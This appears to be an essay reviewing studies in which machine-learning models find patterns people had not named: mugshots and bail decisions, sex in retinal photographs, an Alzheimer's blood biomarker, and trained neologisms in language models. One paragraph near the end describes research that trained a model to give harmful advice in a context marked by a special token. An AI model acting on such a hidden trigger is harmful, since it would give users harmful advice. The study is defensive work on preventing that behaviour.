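Nobody has put the patterns from the relabelling experiment into words, but people have had more success with a pattern in police photographs. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a network to predict from a defendant's mugshot whether a judge would keep that person in jail before trial. Familiar factors such as age, gender and race did not fully explain the accuracy of its predictions. People who studied altered images of faces then named two features that correlated with its predictions.

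The network predicts judges' decisions, not defendants' behaviour. Wu and Zhang's *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016) had made a claim about the people pictured, that classifiers could tell convicted criminals from others by their faces. Ludwig and Mullainathan dismiss as phrenology the idea that a mugshot predicts a defendant's behaviour.

### Predicting a judge's decision

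In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, judges must consider the risk that the person will flee or commit another offence. Ludwig and Mullainathan used records of 51,751 arrests between 2017 and 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. Judges detained about 23 percent of the defendants. The researchers trained their models on 22,696 cases and reported results for 9,604 cases with different defendants.

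One model used the defendant's age, gender, charge and criminal record. The other, a neural network, used only the pixels of the mugshot. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen detained defendant had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The mugshot model scored 62.5 percent and the two models together scored 78 percent, so the mugshot model alone achieved 12.5 of the 28 points above guessing, or 45 percent. By R², the share of the variation in decisions that a model accounts for, the mugshot model scored about a quarter as high as the two combined.

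The photograph and the case file overlap, so these figures do not show how much the photograph adds. For example, the file records gender, which a network can usually tell from a face. But the photograph clearly matters. Judges detained the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions from the photograph 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference in detention rates between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

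### How much of the signal was new?

The network could have rediscovered influences people already knew about. To check, Ludwig and Mullainathan collected data on age, gender, race and skin tone. They also paid online workers to rate the faces for attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, traits that psychologists had already linked to how people judge faces.

People may also recognise things they cannot describe, so the researchers showed workers pairs of mugshots and paid them for correctly guessing which defendant the judge had detained. The workers were right 51.4 percent of the time. That figure is not directly comparable with the network's 62.5 percent, because the researchers had matched each pair by gender, race and age, which removed some of the easiest clues.

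Together, these factors, including the guesses, accounted for 22 percent of the variation in the network's predictions, and gender alone accounted for nearly 20 percent. Some of the other 78 percent is the network's mistakes rather than discovery. A better test is whether the network still helps predict the judges' decisions after controlling for the known factors.

Suppose, for illustration, that known factors account for 4 percent of the variation in judges' decisions, a network's predictions account for 10 percent, and the two together account for 11 percent. The network adds 11 − 4 = 7 points to what people knew, and its other 3 points overlap with the known factors. If people then name a new feature that raises the share for known factors from 4 to 6 percent while the total stays at 11, the network's addition falls from 7 points to 5, which are still unnamed.

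The real figures, for the known factors without the workers' guesses, are much smaller:

| Predictors | Share of variation in judges' decisions |
|---|---|
| Known factors | 1.62% |
| The network's predictions | 3.31% |
| Both together | 3.70% |

The network added 2.08 percentage points beyond the guesses, about 63 percent of the 3.31 percent it explained alone. Together, the network and the guesses explained only 3.80 percent. A mugshot leaves most of a judge's decision unexplained, but with 9,604 cases the network's contribution is far too large to be chance.

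### Putting the pattern into words

Saliency maps did not help name the pattern. When the researchers tried one on a network that predicts age, it highlighted almost the whole face. Even a more selective map would have shown only where on the face to look, without identifying which feature mattered there.

They decided to change the faces instead. Altering the pixels directly, as attackers do to make adversarial examples, produced pictures that no longer looked like real faces. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore trained a second network to generate realistic mugshots and allowed only changes that led to another realistic face. They then went through five steps:

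1. They took an artificial face and altered it to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention. In one pair, the two versions had predictions of 41 and 13 percent.
2. They showed 54 online participants 50 such pairs each, asked which face the judge would detain, and told them the answer every time. Accuracy started near chance and reached 67 percent after 30 pairs.
3. They asked the participants to describe the differences. Nearly 40 percent mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.
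4. They had 343 other workers rate the real mugshots for grooming on a nine-point scale.
5. They checked whether these ratings predicted the network's output and the judges' decisions.

To find a second feature, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a new network on pairs of detained and released defendants with similar grooming and skin tone. Another 52 participants looked at the resulting faces, and about 22 percent of their comments concerned a wide or full face, a feature the researchers call "heavy-faced".

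Both features predicted release. The table gives the change that goes with an increase of one standard deviation in each rating, before allowing for other factors:

| Feature | Network's predicted detention rate | Judges' actual detention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | −1.7 percentage points | −2.0 percentage points |
| Heavy-faced | −2.2 percentage points | −2.8 percentage points |

The result for heavy faces is more robust than the one for grooming. It hardly changed when the researchers controlled for grooming and all the known factors. With similar controls, the association between grooming and the judges' decisions fell by about half and was only borderline significant, perhaps because well-groomed people also tend to look competent.

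### What remains without a name

With the two new features included, everything that people had named accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. The named factors and the workers' guesses accounted for 2.18 percent of the variation in the judges' decisions, and adding the network raised this to 3.87 percent. The network added 1.69 percentage points, compared with 2.08 before the new features were included, so about four-fifths of its contribution remains unnamed.

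This remainder is a possible measure of machine-unique knowledge. Unlike the novelty score for AlphaZero's concepts, it counts only patterns that help predict something in the world. But it can overstate the gap between what machines and people know, because familiar factors that researchers forgot to include or measured badly also end up in the remainder.

Grooming was hard to measure. Two workers' ratings of the same face had a correlation of only 0.14. The researchers averaged about 11 ratings per photograph, which by the usual formula gives a reliability of about 0.64. Grooming accounted for 2.5 percent of the variation in the network's predictions, and with perfect ratings the figure might have been about 3.9 percent. That would still leave most of the gap unexplained, but other factors may also have been measured imprecisely.

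### Knowledge people use and knowledge they can state

The network learned the pattern from judges, so in one sense people had it first. This complicates the picture of two overlapping sets, because whether the pattern was already in H depends on how H is defined. It was if H includes everything that guides human behaviour, but it probably wasn't if H includes only what people can state.

People often use knowledge that they cannot state. Native speakers, for example, follow rules of grammar they have never heard of. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention the economist David Autor's name for this, "Polanyi's paradox". But while speakers' unstated grammar helps them speak correctly, a judge who is unconsciously harsher on untidy defendants may be making a mistake, and it would be odd to count that mistake as knowledge.

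Judges detain people with thin faces more often, and a judge's decisions can be evidence of this habit even if the judge is unaware of it. If no one had noticed the habit, the fact that judges have it could be machine-unique knowledge, even though every example came from a person.

It is less certain whether anyone had noticed, because the researchers did not interview the judges. They asked 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges make these decisions. Apart from race, nobody mentioned the defendant's appearance. After looking at mugshots, a few mentioned grooming, and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Fifteen people is a small sample. Advice to look tidy in court is not new, so heavy-facedness is the better candidate for a discovery.

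The staff's guesses also seemed to contain information that the network's predictions lacked. In a sample of 360 photographs, the guesses accounted for 1.65 percent of the variation in judges' decisions and the predictions for 1.66 percent. Together they accounted for 3.38 percent, slightly more than the sum, so the two sources hardly overlapped. If that holds in a larger sample, the staff had human-only knowledge about which faces judges detain, some of which they may not have been able to put into words.

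People already knew what a tidy person or a full face looks like, but not that these features were connected with detention. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their method cannot produce a wholly new concept, because someone has to be able to name it. Anything people have no words for would stay in the unexplained remainder, mixed with error and with ordinary factors nobody measured. Other researchers have tried training new words into a model for such cases.

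### Is it really the face?

A defendant who looks dishevelled may be poor, ill or addicted to drugs, and the judge may be responding to that. Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for drug arrests and had workers rate the photographs for signs of mental illness and social class, and the two mugshot features still predicted detention. But a stranger's impression of a photograph is a poor measure of income. The data count defendants as released if they posted cash bail within three days, so part of the pattern could reflect who was able to pay.

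An experiment gives some support to the idea that appearance itself matters. Online participants acted as judges and saw artificial faces with randomly assigned charges and criminal records. The researchers also randomly varied the grooming or fullness of the faces. Participants were more likely to detain defendants who looked less groomed or had thinner faces. The effects of grooming and fullness were about as large as raising a defendant's predicted rearrest risk by 4 and 6 percentile points, respectively. Actual poverty or addiction cannot explain this because the faces were artificial, although participants could have inferred either from the picture. The participants were also not real judges, and the researchers say only a field experiment could settle the question.

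Judges might also be using the face as a rough guide to risk. Among released defendants, a one-unit increase in the network's prediction went with a 0.61-unit increase in rearrest. A one-unit increase in predicted rearrest risk went with a 0.61-unit increase in detention. If judges used faces only as a sign of risk, the link between the network's prediction and detention should be about 0.61 × 0.61 = 0.37, but it was 0.70. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that the pattern reflects errors by judges. But by these figures, risk could account for a little over half of the link. The calculation is also uncertain because there are no rearrest data for people in jail, and police officers, who may share the judges' biases, decide whom to arrest.

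The participants who named the features may have imposed familiar words on vague differences, as people do with inkblots. Ludwig and Mullainathan did not name the features themselves because they anticipated this problem. But participants who had seen mostly different pairs of faces still tended to mention grooming, and the separate ratings of real mugshots predicted the network's output. So the words refer to something real, though they may only approximate what the network uses. A direct test would change only the grooming in a photograph and measure how far the prediction moves.

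All the court decisions come from one county. The researchers set aside 19,009 cases until the journal had accepted their paper, then repeated the main analyses and found similar results. They included 4,759 cases from the last six months of the period, when judges detained only 15 percent of defendants. The pattern therefore seems to have held despite some change in local practice, but judges elsewhere may respond to different things. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) uses prison photographs from Illinois, but it audits how four vision-language models (which process both pictures and text) predict bail decisions. It selects the photographs by race and gender, so it does not test whether judges outside Mecklenburg County respond to grooming or heavy faces.

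## Medical and biological models that find unknown signals

Networks in medicine and biology often predict something about the body that doctors can check by other means, whereas the mugshot network predicted the decisions of judges, who may have been wrong about the defendants. For example, networks can tell from a photograph of the retina whether a patient is a man or a woman, which eye doctors could not do.

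### Telling men from women by the retina

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye. Blood vessels branch from the optic disc, a pale circle where the optic nerve leaves the eye. To one side is the fovea, a small pit that gives the sharpest vision. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on these photographs from 284,335 patients to predict age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and other risk factors for heart disease.

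They tested the networks on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. For sex, the AUC, the accuracy measure Ludwig and Mullainathan used for their mugshot model, was 0.97 in both groups. This means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's, the network rated the man's as more likely to be male 97 percent of the time. Its accuracy on single photographs would be roughly 91 percent if the scores for each sex follow a bell curve.

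Sex is a better example of an unknown signal in retinal photographs than heart disease is. A network that used these photographs to predict heart attacks and similar events within five years had an AUC of 0.70, but age alone reached 0.66. Since the photographs reveal a patient's age, a network could predict heart attacks from them to some extent without finding any other signal.

The network might also have used something unrelated to the retina. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) mentions a half-serious suggestion that it was detecting traces of mascara. Poplin's test photographs came from the same two sources as the training photographs, so they cannot rule out every artefact of this kind. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) provides a better check, using a different network.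 It reports 86.5 percent accuracy on UK Biobank photographs and 78.6 percent on 252 photographs from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Most of the drop came from patients with disease at the fovea. In healthy eyes, accuracy at the new hospital was 85.4 percent, so the signal is probably in the eye.

### What the networks might be using

Poplin and colleagues made maps of the areas that mattered to each prediction. For predictions of sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc. But the maps came from separate networks that were smaller and less accurate than the researchers' best ones.

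Dieck and colleagues trained their own network, which identified sex correctly in 82.9 percent of photographs, and used it to test possible explanations. One was that the network detected a patchwork in the light-sensitive cells of women's retinas, which might arise because women normally have two X chromosomes and each cell switches one off at random. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and therefore no patchwork. The network still classified 33 of their 36 photographs as female, so it was probably not relying on the patchwork.

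The researchers then covered parts of 120 photographs with a grey square, one place at a time, and recorded how the network's answer changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80 percent of the photographs, and covering the area around the fovea did in about half. They marked the disc and fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but neither their sizes nor the distance between them separated the sexes well. After viewing hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly and confidently, they noticed that the upper and lower blood vessels tend to leave the disc at a narrower angle in women.

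Yamashita and colleagues had just reported a similar difference. They examined the vessels because an earlier scanning study had found that women's eyeballs are shaped slightly more like rugby balls, which brings the upper and lower vessels closer together. Some of the relevant anatomy was therefore already in H, but eye doctors had little reason to use it to identify sex until a network showed it was possible.

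Yamashita's group also measured the colour around the disc, the disc's shape and other known features. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023), a later paper by the group, reports that a formula combining these measurements had an AUC of 0.779 in young adults. A network's advantage might therefore come partly from computing power, since it can weigh dozens of slight differences at once and a doctor cannot.

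### Teaching people to see the difference

Dieck and colleagues built an online quiz from their findings. Participants read a tutorial on visible signs such as the vessel angle, practised on 50 photographs with feedback, and then classified 50 more without it. They averaged 54 percent, which was better than guessing but far below the network's 82.9 percent. The best scored around 70 percent, and ophthalmologists did no better than other participants. The researchers report 210 participants, although their counts of 30 ophthalmologists and 190 others add up to 220.

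Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, had more success. Their own network was weak, with an AUC of 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another, because they had only 3,306 photographs to train it on. They used it as a source of ideas, which they then tested without it:

1. They mapped the areas the network relied on, and altered photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. The more male versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.
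2. They turned these impressions into 14 specific hypotheses, such as that men's retinal vessels have more branches.
3. They measured each feature in 100 new photographs and kept nine hypotheses.
4. They tested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five held up.

The table gives the size of the five differences in standard deviations:

| Feature of men's eyes | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
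|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| More branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More of the upper outer quarter covered by vessels | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |

All five differences were smaller the second time, as usually happens when researchers select the largest results from a small sample. The published p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, only the results for branches, branching points and the dark ring would remain significant. The largest of the five differences was 0.30 standard deviations, so comparing a man's eye with a woman's on that measure would show the expected difference only about 58 percent of the time.

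Delavari and colleagues then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had no experience with such photographs. Participants first saw 100 pairs of photographs, each showing one man's retina and one woman's, and picked the man's. After about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, they took the test again. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6 to 65.9 percent and the novices' from 52.0 to 66.2 percent.

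Years of looking at retinas therefore gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to an experiment on telling male from female chicks, a skill that normally takes long experience. Researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, who quickly did as well as professionals. Finding the sign may be the difficult part, and a network could help with that even if it cannot explain what it has found.

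This study gives better evidence of learning than the AlphaZero study because it had more participants and scored their answers against facts about the patients rather than a machine's choices. But it also lacked a control group that practised with feedback and without explanations. The participants did better than they could have using any one of the five signs alone, so they either combined several or picked up others while practising.

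Because the participants chose between paired photographs, their scores can be compared directly with an AUC. They did about as well as Delavari's network, and the researchers suggest that people may have learned everything the network had learned. Similar scores do not show this, since the people and the network could have been right about different pairs. Poplin's network would get about 97 of 100 pairs right, though on different photographs, so people with this training still cannot detect most of what the best networks can.

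Researchers are still studying the remaining signal. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) use the same approach to ask whether an eye disease caused by diabetes looks different in men and women. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the specific features that predict sex as elusive.

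### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

The retina researchers had to guess from pictures what their networks had found. A sparse autoencoder lists the features inside a model without researchers having to decide beforehand what to look for. They now use it on protein and DNA models as well as language models.

It is meant to untangle features that overlap through superposition, which makes a single unit respond to several unrelated things. The method works as follows:

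1. Researchers run the model on a large number of inputs and record the activations, z, at one layer.
2. They train a second, much simpler network to turn each z into a longer list of scores, f₁ to fₘ, one for each feature. Nearly all the scores for any one input must be zero, which is what "sparse" refers to.
3. This second network must also rebuild z from the scores:

z ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

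Here d₁ to dₘ are directions the network learns, one for each feature, and b is a constant list of numbers. Training adjusts the scores and directions until the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

4. For each feature, the researchers look at the inputs that give it the highest scores and try to work out what those inputs have in common.

Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations are (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), which takes two features, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which takes one. Sparsity favours the second option. If the model was representing two separate things, the researchers would then have a feature that the model does not use.

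Like the search for AlphaZero's concepts, sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that a model stores features as directions in its activations. They may therefore break up a feature that the model stores in another form.

### Features that match nothing known

In biology, researchers can compare the features with public databases that record what many parts of known proteins do. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. Suppose a feature in a protein model is active at 100 positions in these chains, 80 of which bind zinc, and the database lists 160 zinc-binding positions in the same proteins. Then 80 percent of the positions where the feature is active bind zinc, and the feature picks out half of the listed zinc-binding positions. If the match passes a threshold set in advance, the researchers label the feature "zinc binding".

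Some features will match nothing in the database. It is tempting to treat them as machine-unique knowledge, but a feature without a label could be any of four things:

| What the feature may be | How to check |
|---|---|
| A discovery | Alter those positions in real proteins and measure what changes |
| Noise | Train the autoencoder again from a different starting point and see whether the feature returns |
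| An artefact of the scanner or laboratory | Test the feature on data collected elsewhere |
| Known biology missing from the database | Search the literature and ask specialists |

No single check is enough to show that a feature is a real signal. A feature that reappears every time a model is trained could still reflect an artefact that is in the training data each time. The share of features without a label is also a poor measure of the gap between what models and people know, because it rises when researchers choose a stricter threshold or a less complete database.

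### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease in blood

Researchers have also used a sparse autoencoder to look for a new sign of disease. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biological model developer Prima Mente published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. They studied Pleiades, Prima Mente's model of human DNA and of methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active.

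Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente used the Pleiades model to process fragments from 81 people in Oxford, about half of whom had a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, and trained a classifier on the model's activations to tell the two groups apart. Earlier research had connected the disease with changes in methylation, so the researchers expected the classifier to depend mainly on methylation.

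Using linear probes, researchers could read both methylation and the length of each fragment from the last layer of Pleiades. This showed that the information was present, but not that the classifier used it. To find out what the classifier used, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how much a slight change in each feature's score would change the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

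The researchers then tested fragment length without Pleiades. They calculated seven statistics, such as the average length and the share of very short fragments, for each of 354 regions of DNA. Of the resulting 7 × 354 = 2,478 measurements, they kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 random resamples of the Oxford data. They combined these in a simple weighted formula and tried it on 25 people from a separate group of patients, called OPTIMA. They built similar formulas from methylation and from estimates of which types of cell the DNA came from:

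| Measurements used | AUC in the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length probably does better than guessing (0.50). It is much less certain that it generalises better than the other two measurements, because the intervals overlap and the test included few people.

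The signal could also be an artefact of how clinics handle blood. Storage and processing can affect the DNA in blood, so a difference in handling between patients and healthy volunteers might look like a sign of disease. The researchers reduced this risk by ranking the regions within each person, because the ranking would stay the same if poor storage lengthened all of a person's fragments equally. The second group of patients also helps, since its samples were collected separately. But Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect something other than the disease, and that only laboratory work could establish a biological cause.

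The final formula failed to detect Parkinson's disease, with an AUC of 0.51. The researchers take this as a hint that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. The formula could also have failed because another laboratory had prepared the Parkinson's samples differently.

The researchers give another reason to think that Pleiades had learned some biology. Fragment lengths lie along a U-shaped curve in the model's activations, and the researchers connect the curve's shape with lengths of 147 and 167 DNA letters, which correspond to the way DNA winds around proteins in the cell. But they write in one place that the curve bends least near 167 and in another that its bending peaks there, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this evidence.

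### Was the Alzheimer's signal new?

Biologists already knew about fragment lengths, and cancer researchers had been using them to detect tumours since at least 2019. According to Goodfire, nobody had systematically tried them for Alzheimer's disease. As with the heavy-faced defendants, people knew the concept but hadn't made the connection. A biologist who knew the cancer research could have thought to try it, and Goodfire presents the method as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first.

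All nine important features matched named concepts, so the result did not come from the unlabelled features, where a wholly new biological concept would be more likely to appear. Unlike an unlabelled feature, one that tracks fragment length gives researchers something to measure in the next patient.

Other accounts of the result are more confident than the study, which its own researchers call an early proof of concept. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News' *Prima Mente Unlocks Early Stage Alzheimer's Diagnostics with Epigenome Model* treats the new class of biomarkers as demonstrated.

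The companies ran the test on the 25 OPTIMA patients themselves, and they wrote in January 2026 that validation in larger groups was under way. An outside laboratory could check the finding without access to Pleiades by measuring the same 11 quantities in blood from new patients and applying the formula.

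## New words for the concepts of language models

Language models could have concepts that people have no words for, even though they learn mostly from text that people wrote. Someone who read a million letters might notice patterns unknown to the writers, who each know only their own letters, and a model might find similar patterns across its training text. Developers also train models further on ratings and test scores, which can give the models habits that no text describes.

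Unlike a protein model, a language model can answer questions about what it has learned. But people can't ask about a concept that has no name until they have a way to refer to it.

### Why familiar words can mislead

In their position paper on AI and human vocabulary, Hewitt and colleagues recommend coining new words, or neologisms, for the concepts of language models. They assume rather than demonstrate that people and machines divide up the world differently.

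Hewitt and colleagues' clearest example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that OpenAI found in a language model in 2017. Its activation was a fairly good indicator of whether a text was positive or negative. They would call what it tracks "sentiment_M", where M stands for machine. Suppose the unit also responds to exclamation marks and treats sarcastic praise as sincere. Researchers who call it "sentiment" may dismiss these cases as errors, while a new name would remind them that the unit may be tracking something else. Hewitt and colleagues argue that new names reduce confirmation bias, because researchers like finding human ideas in machines and tend to stop looking once they think they have found one.

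A useful new word also needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful, and a word like "thing" is too general. Successful new words such as "doomscroll" fall in between. Hewitt and colleagues think that a complete account of a network's calculations would similarly be too detailed, and a list of its test scores too general.

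Hewitt and colleagues respond to the objection that people don't need new words because they can combine old ones into a longer description. They accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but say it could be too long to use. People would find it hard to talk about houses if they had to describe a house each time instead of using the word. Short words also combine easily, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

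This is a good argument for new words, but it supports a weaker claim than the paper's title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. If a page of ordinary English can describe a model's concept, people can understand that concept with the words they have, and the new word only saves time. The title's claim would require a concept that no description captures, and the paper does not demonstrate one. The paper also acknowledges that having a word for a concept is different from understanding it.

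### How to train a new word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does all its further calculations on those numbers. To teach a model a new word, Hewitt and colleagues change only this list:

1. They add a token to the model's vocabulary and give it the embedding of an existing word as a starting point.
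2. They collect requests that contain the new word. Each comes with a preferred answer, which shows the concept, and a rejected answer, which doesn't.
3. They adjust the new embedding to make the preferred answers more probable, and freeze every other number in the model.
4. They use the word in ordinary requests, alone or combined with other words.

Because the rest of the model stays the same, it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

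For step 3, let r₊ be the probability of the preferred answer divided by its probability before training, and let r₋ be the same ratio for the rejected answer. Training looks for the embedding that minimises the average of

−log σ(β(log r₊ − log r₋)) − log σ(β log r₊)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β is a constant. The first term rewards the preferred answer for gaining on the rejected one. Without the second, training can succeed by making both answers less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further, and in early experiments this made the model's text fall apart. The formula in the paper has a plus sign where the first term needs a minus, but the explanation beside it describes the version given here.

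### Length, variety and "good"

The paper reports three small experiments on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. In the first, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". The preferred answers came from a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which revised its answers to 700 requests until they had the right length. With the ordinary word, Gemma never met the limits on new requests, and one answer, a recipe for tiramisu, was 344 words too short. With the new word, many more of its answers had the right length.

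The second word stood for variety. Gemini saw up to four earlier answers to a request and wrote a different one, and the researchers trained the word on the results. They then had Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Someone guessing at random finds the number within n guesses with probability

1 − (8/9)ⁿ

which is 69 percent for 10 guesses and over 99 percent for 40. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7. A player who only ever guesses two of the nine numbers cannot succeed more than 2/9 of the time, or 22 percent, and Gemma's chance was still only about 20 percent after 100 guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

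The third word was meant to give people one of the model's concepts, unlike the first two, which gave the model human concepts. Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 requests and rated them from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a new word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-rated answers. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" answers. The researchers had never used the word with "not" in training, so the model combined the two by itself.

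The "good" recipe for tiramisu was effusive, and the "not good" one was a refusal on safety grounds. Refusals were often among the answers Gemma rated lowest. So people can learn from the new word that Gemma likes enthusiastic prose and dislikes refusals, but they already have both concepts. The researchers also didn't report how Gemma would rate its answers when asked in plain English for a "good" answer, so it is unclear whether the new word captures anything the old one misses.

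### Asking a model what the word means

In a follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven concepts in a later model, Gemma 3 4B, and asked the model to explain them. For each concept, they used 2,100 example answers that a stronger model had written in response to instructions such as "Be as concise as possible". They gave Gemma the answers but not the instructions.

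The model could still describe some of the concepts. After training on incorrect answers, it described such answers as incomplete or incoherent, and "like a digital shrug". The researchers call this self-verbalization.

A model can make up a definition, so they checked each one by substitution, which they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in a request with the model's own definition and measured how far the answers changed in the right direction:

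share of the gap closed = (result − normal answers) / (training answers − normal answers)

Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2, so a definition that brings the average down to 22.05 closes half of the gap. The researchers tested one-word synonyms and longer descriptions. To produce the longer descriptions, they asked Gemma 12 questions about each new word, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the replies into one instruction.

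| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well, except for long answers. The longer descriptions worked nearly as well on average, which is surprising because the model had never seen the concepts explained.

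But a definition can pass this test and still be wrong. The description for wrong answers scored 127 percent, higher than the word it was supposed to define. It was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, to refuse, or to make spelling mistakes, whereas the training answers were supposed to be factually wrong or flawed. The test could not distinguish between these because it measured only whether an answer was incorrect.

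Gemini may also have contributed to the descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that in the case of "like", Gemini relied on how often Gemma used the word in its replies rather than on Gemma's descriptions of itself. The same could have happened with other concepts. If Gemma answers every question about a word briefly, Gemini can infer that the word relates to brevity. A person could make the same inference, even if Gemma had no self-knowledge.

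### Synonyms that work only for models

In an early experiment, researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word they had trained it to associate with single-sentence answers. Gemma listed "lack" among them and gave a made-up explanation that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Asking for "a lack answer" shortened a tiramisu recipe to a list of ingredients followed by "Repeat". The average length of answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65 percent of the way to a single sentence, even though the synonym had looked like a failure.

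Asking for a "lack" answer also shortened the responses of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they have the same effect on a model but seem unrelated to a human reader. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about both papers, Hewitt adds that "lack" seems to describe the trained word better than "single-sentence" does, because a plain request for one sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone.

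The two models may share a sense of "lack" that people don't have, but people might also guess that a "lack answer" has something missing. The claim that the synonym is machine-only depends on the researchers' own sense of what is odd. They could easily check it by asking people what kind of answer they would expect.

Some of the other synonyms seem to come from the method. The words for short answers started from the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for them included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". So these synonyms may reflect the starting words much more than the trained concepts.

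The substitution results for short answers have the same problem. Asking for an "accurate" answer, with no new word, closed 27 percent of the gap, while "exact", the first synonym on the list, closed 36 percent. A synonym should therefore be compared with the starting word, and "exact" does only slightly better than that. "Lack" is more convincing because the researchers started it from a word with almost no meaning.

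### A concept defined by another model

Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for "likely" answers, meaning answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can define this property but cannot recognize it by reading the text. Gemma produced likely answers 67 percent of the time when the request contained the new word, and 28 percent of the time when it contained five examples instead.

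The word for likely answers may mostly mean "short", however. The researchers trained it together with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers, and many of the short training answers were also likely. When they asked only for a short answer, 72 percent of the results were likely, more than when they asked for a likely one. They point out that requests for answers that were both likely and full of numbers rarely produced short ones, but only 24 percent of the answers to those requests were likely. With examples alone, the figure was 11 percent, so the word probably has some meaning besides "short", although nobody has said what it is.

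Other researchers have used new words to control models without trying to learn from them. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a model on documents that describe AI systems giving harmful advice only in a special context, marked by a new token. They then trained it on harmful advice with the token present. When they tested it without the token, it gave harmful advice about 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that had not seen the documents. Describing the bad behaviour in plain English during training worked better. O'Brien and colleagues chose a new token because it starts with no meaning and developers supply all of it, which also means that people cannot learn anything new from it.

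### Learning from a model in conversation

A single definition may not be enough to teach someone a difficult concept. Kim and colleagues want models to teach through conversation, an approach they call agentic interpretability. The model would offer explanations without waiting for the right question. They call most interpretability research inspective, because researchers examine a model that takes no part in explaining itself.

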